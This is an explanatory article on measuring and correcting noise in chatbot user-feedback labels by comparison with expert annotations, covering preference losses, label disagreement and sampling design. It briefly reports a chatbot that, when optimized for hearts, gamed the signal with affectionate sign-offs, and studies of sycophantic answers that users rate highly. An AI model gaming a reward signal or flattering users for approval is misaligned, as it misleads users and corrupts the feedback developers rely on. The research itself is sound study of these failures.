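# Calibrating labels from chatbot user feedback against expert annotations

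## What user signals and expert labels are, and how noise is defined

A user signal is anything a person does in a deployed product that the developer reads as a judgement of a chatbot's response, such as a thumbs-up, a vote between two answers, or a complaint in the next message. The developer turns the signal into a user label, which a training program can use. The expert set is the small sample of logged items that trusted annotators have also judged. Calibrating user labels means comparing these cheap labels with the annotators' judgements of the same items, then using the comparison to measure and correct errors in the user labels.

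Developers want such labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They instead train language models on human judgements, a practice called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to 2011, when two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours. They list other kinds of feedback that RLHF has since come to use, including judgements of single items, implicit behaviour and natural language.

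### From signal to label

A thumb or an emoji applies to one response. The simplest way to turn it into a label is to give the response a 1 if the signal occurred and a 0 if it did not. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with the heart that users can add to a message from Meta's chatbot. They chose the heart partly because it was associated with users coming back. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

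Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart, so the researchers oversampled those messages until they made up 10% of a training set of one million examples. A message without a heart is labeled 0, but it may still be a good answer. Before oversampling, about a thousand in a million messages have a heart, so if half of the million were good answers, about 499,000 good answers would be labeled 0. A model trained on these labels learns to predict hearts, but this doesn't teach it which answers are bad. It predicted hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores for ten chatbot versions and their live heart rates.

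*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's character chatbots, tests five signals in the same yes-or-no form: hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes.

A side-by-side vote labels a pair of responses. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies ChatGPT's comparison mode, in which a user occasionally sees two responses to the same question and clicks the one they prefer. The log then holds a prompt, two responses and a 0 or 1 marking the winner, so the developer has a preference pair without having to interpret the feedback.

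Written replies have to be classified before they can be used as labels. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort them with a scheme from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. A reply can be praise or one of four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, points out an error, points out an error and explains the fix, or asks for something that was missing. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the user messages late in long conversations. The human labellers agreed fairly well on whether a message was praise, complaint or neither, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.74. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model they prompted to label messages at scale, found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. A label based on a written complaint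 can therefore be wrong because of what the user wrote or because the classifier misread it.

Some grading instructions try to reduce mislabeling by letting the grader abstain when a user's reaction is unclear. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), the grading model first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result and, if so, assigns 100, 80, 20 or 0. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort do not count as clear. *WildReward* (2026) uses a five-step scale whose middle step is for neutral messages such as "Okay, next question." However, its instructions allow the grader to move a neutral message up or down according to the quality of the response. A label produced that way reflects the grader's opinion rather than the user's, so comparing it with expert labels would measure how well the grader agrees with experts.

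Some training methods need pairs of responses, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates only one. One way to build a pair is to take the answer that drew a complaint and the answer that followed it, and label the later one as better. Liu and colleagues used an automatic scorer to compare such answers in logs from a public site where people test chatbots. The later answer was rated better 58% of the time when the scorer was given the complaint, but only 25% of the time when it was given just the original request. The later answer probably suits the complaint but not the request on its own, so pairing the two answers under the original prompt would often produce a wrong label.

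### The expert set and the plan of work

Experts cannot check everything because, as Cai and Li point out, each prompt and its pair of responses is unique, so an expert would have to read every one afresh. The developer also cannot plant test questions with known answers among prompts that users write themselves. Cai and Li add that users often know the subject of their own prompts better than hired annotators do, which is a reason to want their labels.

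A small sample is enough to measure an error rate, provided that it represents the log. The precision of the estimate depends on how many items the experts judge and hardly at all on the size of the log. Some developers also use annotators' judgments for training. Nie and colleagues trained mainly on annotators' preferences and kept user signals as an auxiliary, because the signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering, whereas the team could control the quality of the preference data.

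A team first measures how often user labels and expert labels agree on items that have both. It then models the errors behind the disagreement, including which kinds of items are most prone to them. It corrects the user labels as far as this error model allows, sometimes by replacing a hard yes or no with a probability. It trains a model with a loss function that tolerates the remaining errors, and finally checks the trained model against expert labels not used in any earlier step.

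### Clicks and telephone calls

Search-engine researchers compared user signals with judges' labels long before chatbots. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, asked Cornell students to answer ten questions with Google and recorded their clicks and eye movements. Separate judges ranked the same results by how promising they looked. The researchers found that clicks were hard to interpret as absolute judgements of relevance but easier to interpret as comparisons between results. People mostly scan results from the top, so someone who skips the second link and clicks the third probably preferred the third. Preferences inferred by this rule matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges matched each other 89.5% of the time. For judgements of the whole pages behind the links, the figures were 78.2% and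 86.4%. Agreement between judges sets a practical ceiling for any user signal, so the gap between the two figures matters more than either figure alone. A follow-up article, *Evaluating the accuracy of implicit feedback from clicks and query reformulations* (2007), extended the finding to preferences between results from successive rewordings of a query.

In spoken dialogue, by contrast, user ratings were harder to collect than expert ratings, because a caller who wants a bus time does not want to rate every exchange. Schmitt and colleagues named the expert ratings "interaction quality" in 2011. *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Ultes, Schmitt and Minker, 2013) compared them with users' own satisfaction ratings on 2,897 exchanges from 128 calls by 38 people to a bus information system. The experts were advanced students who listened to the recordings and tried to take the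 caller's point of view. On a five-point scale, the two sets of ratings had a kappa of 0.5, weighted to count near misses as partial agreement, and a rank correlation of 0.66. The researchers considered this close enough to recommend expert ratings in general. They also noted that the correlation would be perfect if one group always rated one point lower than the other, even though the two groups would never give the same rating.

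### The target label, and noise as departure from it

The target label is the judgement that the developer wants the training data to record. Noise is any difference between an observed label and the target label, so it can be defined only after someone has chosen a target. For example, a user's heart reaction to a cheerful goodbye is probably an error if the target is whether the answer was useful, but it may be correct if the target is whether the user enjoyed the chat.

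Expert labels also contain errors. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a sample, then trained a model on one randomly chosen label per pair. Training raised the model's accuracy from 59.0% to 60.2% when measured against single annotators' labels, and from 66.8% to 71.0% when measured on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Accuracy started higher on the unanimous pairs because they are easier, but errors in the single labels had also hidden most of the improvement.

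Random error makes measurements sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it averages out over many measurements. A kitchen scale with a trembling needle has this kind of error. Cai and Li model careless voters similarly, and in the extreme case a user picks one of the two responses by tossing a fair coin. Systematic error shifts measurements in one direction, so averaging does not remove it. For example, if nobody resets the scale after putting a bowl on it, every reading is too high by the weight of the bowl.

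User signals contain much systematic error. Joachims and colleagues found a bias towards the first Google result. When they secretly swapped the top two results, users who clicked only one of them chose the upper link in 10 of 17 cases, even though judges rated the lower one more relevant. In chatbot logs, Liu and colleagues saw users praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused, while Han and colleagues saw users withhold hearts from proper refusals. Hearts also cluster at the ends of conversations. When Han's team heavily optimized a chatbot for hearts, it began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

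Label noise can also be uniform or instance-dependent. Under uniform noise, every item has the same chance of a wrong label, as when a clerk miscopies one form in twenty regardless of what is on it. Under instance-dependent noise, the chance depends on the item, as when a clerk confuses 1 with 7 and so makes mistakes only on forms that contain those digits.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, define uniform noise in preference pairs by a flip rate ε, the fixed probability, below one half, that the observed preference is the reverse of the true one. For example, if one vote in five is decided by a coin toss, whatever the prompt, half of those votes are wrong on average and ε is 0.1. Noise in real products is less uniform. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it later to the final answer,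 so a useful question looks worse than it was. The ratio of positive to negative labels also differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore score well on those labels by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

Instance-dependent noise need not systematically favor one kind of answer. Users comparing two answers to a hard medical question may guess, so their errors are common on such questions but random.

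### Scores, reward models and the DPO loss

To train on preference pairs, a developer needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives each response a score and makes the probability that A beats B depend on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt together with any earlier conversation, $A$ and $B$ are two responses to it, $A \succ B$ means that the judge prefers $A$, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of $A$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability. The model also allows for honest disagreement. With a lead of 0.4, careful judges would choose the lower-scored response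 about four times in ten. Flips, as Chowdhury and colleagues define them, are in addition to this disagreement.

Nobody observes the scores, so the developer trains a reward model, $r_\phi$, to estimate them. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, and $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard loss as

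$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the response that the label marks as better, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$. The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without drifting far from the model it started as.

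Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any score $r$, the chatbot that best balances high scores against drift gives response $y$ the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. In this expression $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how costly drift is, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, plus a term in $Z(x)$. That term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss on the chatbot itself. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the chatbot in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, and let $s_\theta(x,y)$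 stand for $\beta$ times the log of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Both losses treat every label as correct, though variants such as cDPO and rDPO include the flip rate. The margin is the number inside $\sigma$. When the model already favours the right response by a margin of 3, a correct label adds about 0.05 to the loss. A reversed label adds about 3.05, and its gradient with respect to the margin is about twenty times as large, so a few flips can offset many correct labels. If the target always favours the same response on some kind of pair and a fraction ε of the labels are reversed, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which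 is about 2.9 for 5% flips and 1.4 for 20%. The model becomes less confident but still prefers the right response. If users favour the worse response on that kind of pair more than half the time, the margin becomes negative, and more data of the same kind makes the model prefer the worse response more reliably.

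## Deciding whose judgement the labels should match

When an expert disagrees with a user label, the developer has to decide why before counting the disagreement as an error. The program that turned the user's signal into a label may have misread it, the user may have been mistaken, or the user may have known or wanted something that the expert could not see.

One exchange can fit all three explanations. A user asks how long to boil an egg. The chatbot answers ten minutes, asks whether the user is cooking for two, and gets the reply "No, six." A complaint classifier labels the answer bad, while an expert who checks a cookbook labels it good. If the user meant six people, the classifier misclassified an ordinary reply as a complaint. If the user believes that six minutes gives a hard yolk, the user is mistaken. If the user wanted a soft yolk, the complaint is fair, and the expert graded the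 answer as if the user wanted a hard one.

The right fix for a disagreement depends on its cause. If the classifier misread the user's signal, the classifier needs improving, and the disagreement is not evidence that the user was wrong. If the user was mistaken, the label should change to match the expert's. If the expert lacked information, changing the label would introduce an error. Suppose that expert and user labels differ on 150 of 500 items, and that closer reading traces 50 of these to misread signals, 60 to mistaken users and 40 to information the experts lacked. If both labels are right wherever they agree, the user labels are wrong on 110 items, or 22%, and the expert labels on 40. A developer who assumes that the expert is always right would overestimate the error rate of the user labels at 30%, and would introduce 40 errors by changing correct labels to match the expert's.

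### Misread complaints

Written feedback is the easiest kind to misread. Liu and colleagues studied it in two public collections of chat logs, LMSYS and WildChat. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots, and WildChat from a free service whose users shared their conversations in return for access to GPT models. Earlier work had labelled only selected messages, so the researchers hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Two of them labelled about half of the conversations independently. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for telling praise, complaint and neither apart, 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback at all, and 0.60 when they also had to name the type of complaint.

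GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Its accuracy was 41.6% on whether a message contained feedback, 55.4% on whether it was praise, complaint or neither, and 49.0% on the full set of six labels. It is odd that the yes-or-no accuracy was the lowest, because sorting a message correctly into praise, complaint or neither also settles whether it contains feedback. The figures probably come from separate runs. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, the model's accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 81.1%, so a developer who tests a classifier only on messages that contain feedback will overestimate its accuracy.

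Some messages do not fit a single label. One user wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which both praises the answer and complains that it stopped early. The researchers treated every complaint as a comment on the latest response, although users sometimes mean an earlier one.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn complaints, once with the complaint in its prompt and once from the original request alone. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on rewritten answers from each collection, so each benchmark had four comparisons. On MTBench, a set of 80 short two-turn questions, training on the rewrites that used the complaint raised the score in three of the four. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex questions, it lowered the score in all four, in the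 worst case from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely.

They also tried a simpler method that encourages answers users praised and discourages answers users complained about. With LMSYS feedback, it left Vicuna's MTBench score at 6.09 and lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

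### Complaints that a judge cannot check

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that users' complaints improve answers and that automatic judges fail to detect the improvement. They dispute the view that user feedback is too noisy to help.

In their cleanest test, the researchers took 500 difficult prompts with answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one of four kinds of error into each answer: a cause swapped with its effect, a missing essential detail, a wrong name or number, or a reversed logical condition. For example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts might lose its condition, so that it deletes every account. The model that inserted the errors also wrote short complaints like those a hurried user might type. Two models of different sizes then revised each corrupted answer with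 and without the complaint, and a stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, checked whether the revision had fixed the error. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

| Answers | Revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% |
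| Real complaints | Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9%, which differ from the figures in its tables, but the gain is large in both. Even a complaint that the answer was wrong, with no further detail, carries about as much information as a thumbs-down and raised the share of fixed errors by about 3 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

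Gemini-3.1-Pro then compared the two revisions of each answer, this time without the complaint in its prompt. The researchers looked at pairs where only the revision made with the complaint had passed the earlier check, so a good judge should always have chosen that revision. On real complaints, the judge chose it in 34% of the Gemini-3-Flash pairs and 54% of the Qwen3-8B pairs. On planted errors, it did so in 54.6% and 80.9% of pairs, respectively. Revisions made without a complaint contained more stylistic changes, which the judge tended to prefer.

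The planted errors are the stronger evidence, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. On a sample of those errors, human annotators agreed well with the automatic check, with a kappa of 0.81. On real complaints the kappa was only 0.24, so the 34% and 54% come from a check that people often disagreed with. The check also measured whether a revision did what the user demanded, so a model that has read the complaint can pass by obeying a user who is wrong. As a partial safeguard, the researchers filtered the complaints, keeping only those that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. The filter kept 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer accepted 86.1% of a sample of its decisions.

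The reply does not refute the training results of Liu and colleagues, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model on them. However, GPT-4 graded the answers on both MTBench and WildBench in the training experiments, so a preference for polish may have affected those scores too.

The study tested LLM judges, so applying its finding to human experts is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for questions of intent, because an expert who reads only the request knows no more than the LLM judge about what the user wanted. It is weaker for questions of fact, because an expert can run the code or look up the date. Even so, the researchers gave up on having people compare the revisions because the answers were too long and the topics too varied.

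Outsiders also have trouble reading what people feel. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people reported for their own posts with the emotions that other people and language models inferred from them. Kappas ranged from 0 to 0.45. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of prompts written by software developers, annotators label how satisfied the user seems rather than whether the answer was correct, because judging correctness would require a full understanding of the task and the user's intent. They can mark a message "Cannot Judge" after about three minutes.

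### Approval of wrong or harmful answers

Users are often mistaken about facts, particularly when an answer is well written. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers by people. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of those answers contained misinformation. In interviews, they gave polite language, a textbook style and thoroughness as reasons for their preference. A vote for such an answer may accurately reflect how it reads, but it is wrong as a label for correctness.

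Flattery has a similar effect. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated answers from a chatbot that took their side about 9% higher in quality than answers from one that did not, although the flattering answers could worsen their judgement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model several sets of instructions. On a benchmark where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy above agreement was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants rated the more accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying. They had discussed topics such as a four-day working week with it or asked it for comments on their emails, so the low ratings did not come from misjudging the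 benchmark's facts. Ratings can therefore fall when a developer makes a model more accurate, so a low rating should not be taken as a sign of error.

The problem also appears in ratings from real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that they might leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't their own, or actions at odds with their values. Conversations with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than usual. Among the few cases where the researchers could see what happened next, some users had sent messages that Claude drafted for them and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to Claude. A thumbs-up can record a real preference that the same person rejects a week later, so the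 developer has to decide whether the target label should reflect the user's judgement when they gave the rating or their later one.

Expert training helps people notice some of these faults, but the benefit is limited. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) collected chatbot replies to people venting or seeking advice on Reddit. They asked raters whether each reply endorsed the writer's account of events, for example by agreeing that a friend was to blame. By majority vote, lay raters caught 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both marked. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The trained raters agreed with each other only moderately on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. Lay raters also judged replies to other people's posts, so the result may not hold for users reading replies to their own. Endorsement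 isn't always a fault either, since sometimes the friend was to blame.

### Legitimate differences

Annotators can disagree without any of them making an error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the individual votes behind two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which originally came with only the combined labels and had at least three annotators judging each pair. After excluding ties and cases where everyone had only a slight preference, they found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

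They then read samples of these pairs to find out why the annotators disagreed, allowing more than one reason per pair. Length was the most common reason, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words. Format contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively. In about a fifth of cases, the prompt had more than one reasonable reading. For example, when two models were asked to pretend to be a database server, one described itself in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt. Factual errors and similar failures contributed to only 14% and 24%. Taste or an unclear prompt influenced over three quarters of the disagreements.

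The percentages come from hired annotators judging other people's prompts, so they may not hold for users and experts. The difference matters most for unclear prompts, because the annotators had to guess what the writer meant, while a user who wrote the prompt knows. Having written the prompt doesn't make a user a better judge of length and format than another user who likes long answers.

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models scored the two responses about as far apart on contested pairs, where annotators disagreed, as on pairs where they agreed, even when the training data included every individual vote. An LLM judge named a winner in 73.8% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. Changing a contested label to match the expert's taste would therefore teach the model a confident preference that many users do not share.

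The researchers built a reward model that represents disagreement directly. Instead of a single score, each response gets a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the scores of responses $A$ and $B$ is then also normal:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two scores. In training, the researchers set it higher when more annotators called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a lead of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. The area under the curve in each range is the predicted share of annotators who would choose that label. To find contested pairs, the researchers compute $|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant they tune on separate data.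 The result is low when the means are close together compared with the spread.

The model identified contested pairs better than ordinary reward models did, but not reliably. Given a random contested pair and a random pair that annotators agreed on, it ranked the contested one as more divisive with probability 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, where guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary reward models scored slightly below 0.5. A developer who needs to know whether a particular pair is contested still has to ask several people.

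### Unstable preferences

Sometimes the person giving the label has no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same annotator. In the PRISM dataset, 136 of 683 such pairs had ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting from the chatbot, at 10, 50 and 100. In another dataset, PluriHarms, an annotator gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests to sabotage a nuclear reactor.

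The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of exactly repeated exchanges by likely cause. In 25, they thought the content gave no basis for a preference, as with the greeting, and they recommend discarding or downweighting such ratings. In 14, they thought the annotator had formed an opinion on the spot, with a different consideration in mind each time. For example, an even-handed answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. They would keep these ratings but interpret them with caution, and improve the question next time. Four looked like careless reading or confusion about the task, which calls for changing the task or screening the annotators. One looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions do not describe annotations in general, because the researchers sorted only inconsistent ratings.

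Annotator inconsistency can also bias labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a reward model trained on the remaining labels would be better.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly people hold a preference just after stating it. Fifty participants chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many justified a choice they had not made. This doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because some explanations fitted the response the participant had really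 chosen, and a person can have a reason for a choice but forget which text it was about.

Wu also trained reward models after reversing 30% of the labels in a public dataset. The models learned almost nothing when the reversed labels belonged to the pairs with the smallest score differences, but were largely unaffected when they belonged to the pairs with the largest. It may therefore be safer to leave a close pair out of training than to guess its label.

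### Assigning each question to the expert, the user or neither

The evidence supports choosing whose judgement to match according to the kind of question being labelled. Liu and colleagues leave open whose preferences a model should follow, and a developer can't settle that from agreement rates. But the developer can still assign each question to the user or the expert, whoever is better placed to answer it.

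| Question | Who sets the target label | What to do when user and expert disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: should the chatbot give this response at all? | The expert, applying a written policy | Use the expert's label, and set the item aside if experts disagree |
| Facts: is the answer true, and does the code run? | The expert, using sources or tests | Use the expert's label, unless the user supplied evidence that the expert had missed |
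| Intent: did the response do what this user wanted? | The user | Keep the user's label, and put the stated wish in the training prompt |
| Taste: length, format and tone | Neither | Do not count the difference as an error |
| No basis for a preference, as with a greeting | Neither | Leave the item out |

When an item raises several questions, the order in which they are settled matters. User approval should not settle a safety question, because users sometimes praise an answer when the chatbot should have refused. Nor does their approval make a false claim in an answer true. Intent comes next, and the user's label is reliable only when read together with the wish that explains it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. The complaint is right for that user, but a model trained to prefer the vegan recipe for the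 original request would serve most other users badly.

When users disagree over a matter of taste, a developer can keep the votes as a proportion, so if 60% of users prefer the first response in a pair, the label is 0.6. A product that adapts to each person can follow that person's taste, but a model that behaves the same for everyone needs a single style. The developer should choose that style openly instead of presenting the expert's taste as a correction to the users' votes.

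To find out which question is behind a disagreement, an expert can judge the response twice, first from the conversation up to that point and then after reading the user's reaction. If the verdict changes, the reaction probably contained information the expert lacked. If it stays the same and the expert can point to an error in the complaint, the user was mistaken. If the expert can't find one, the difference is probably a matter of taste. None of these studies tested this procedure, and a confident complaint might sway an expert who was right the first time. The procedure also works only when the user has explained the reaction, so it won't help much with a bare thumbs-down.

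The strongest objection to the rule is that experts can disagree about safety, where it gives them the final say. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists used the same instructions and scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health messages. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation (1 is perfect), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. Agreement was lowest on responses about suicide and self-harm, where developers most need reliable labels.

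Better measurement may not solve this, because the psychiatrists differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and in interviews each gave a coherent reason. One prioritised immediate safety, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and another gave more weight to culture. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that erases the reasoning behind them. A developer who hires one psychiatrist adopts that person's clinical philosophy, perhaps without realising it, and then records every user who disagrees as wrong.

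Three psychiatrists are a small sample, and they judged single replies without the history a clinician would normally have. Still, the objection is serious enough to limit which questions the developer can leave to experts under the rule. Experts can judge whether a response follows a specific policy, such as giving a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide, but they can't be relied on to agree about how "safe" it is on a scale of one to five. The developer then has to defend the policy itself, and high agreement among the experts who apply it is not evidence that the policy is right. If the policy doesn't cover an item and the experts disagree about it, the item has no target label, and the developer should not count the user's answer as an error.

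## Drawing and labelling the expert set

Once the developer has decided which questions experts should settle, the team defines the population of logged items, draws a sample, prepares each item, has experts label it, adjudicates their disagreements, and splits the results into one part for fitting and one for testing. Mistakes in the early steps are the hardest to repair. Experts can relabel an item, but if the team sampled only complaints, careful labelling won't make the sample represent the whole log.

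### Defining the population

The population is the set of items to which the measured error rate will apply. A developer who plans to train on three months of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from English-language conversations should list those items and decide whether an item is one response or a pair of responses. If the training data will also treat a missing reaction as a 0, the population should include messages without reactions.

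Rated answers do not represent unrated ones, because people choose when to react and their reactions cluster at certain moments, as hearts do at the end of a chat. The error rate among thumbs-up answers is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate among unrated ones. Liu and colleagues met a similar problem when GPT-4o-mini did much worse on whole conversations than on messages chosen because they contained feedback.

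Items from one conversation share a user and a topic, so five of them provide less information than five from separate conversations. The simplest fix is to draw one item per conversation. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) did this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, taking 100 turns from 100 different conversations about films.

### Random, stratified and targeted draws

In a simple random draw, every item has the same chance of selection, so the share of wrong labels in the sample estimates the share in the log. This method works poorly for rare signals. If one message in a thousand has a heart, a sample of 600 will usually contain one heart or none.

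A stratified draw avoids this by dividing the log into groups, such as thumbs-down on coding questions, and taking a set number of items from each. The developer can then oversample a rare signal enough to measure its error rate. A targeted draw concentrates on doubtful items, such as those where a reward model's score conflicts with the user's feedback. It finds more errors per hour of expert time, which helps a team that wants to repair labels or learn what goes wrong.

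Oversampling and targeting both distort the estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose a log has 10,000 user labels, of which 1,000 look doubtful. If experts judge 300 doubtful items and 300 ordinary ones, doubtful items make up half of the expert set but only a tenth of the log.

| Group | Items in log | Items judged | Chance of selection | Errors found | Errors implied in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
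| Doubtful | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 | 120 | 120 / 0.3 = 400 |
| Ordinary | 9,000 | 300 | 1/30 | 30 | 30 × 30 = 900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 600 | | 150 | 1,300 |

The raw error rate in the sample is 150 out of 600, or 25%. The rate in the log is 13%. The sample overstates it because half of the judged items are doubtful, compared with a tenth of the log. Weighting each item by the inverse of its selection probability removes the bias:

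$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{e_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the size of the log, $S$ is the expert set, $\pi_i$ is the probability that item $i$ was drawn into $S$, and $e_i$ is 1 if the user label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Each ordinary item in $S$ represents 30 items in the log, and each doubtful item represents about three.

The method works only if the developer recorded the selection probabilities and none of them is zero. If a team sends experts only the 300 most doubtful items, every other item has a selection probability of zero, and no weighting can recover the error rate among those items. The weights also reduce precision somewhat. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 3.1 points, compared with 2.7 for a simple random draw of 600. Targeting is therefore a poor choice when the developer wants only the overall rate.

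### How many items to judge

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn items agree with the expert, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin is about 1.96 times as large. With 75% agreement on 50 items, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25 / 50}$, or 6.1 points, which gives a margin of 12.

| Items judged | 95% margin at 75% agreement |
|---|---|
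| 30 | ±15.5 points |
| 50 | ±12.0 points |
| 100 | ±8.5 points |
| 200 | ±6.0 points |
| 600 | ±3.5 points |
| 2,400 | ±1.7 points |

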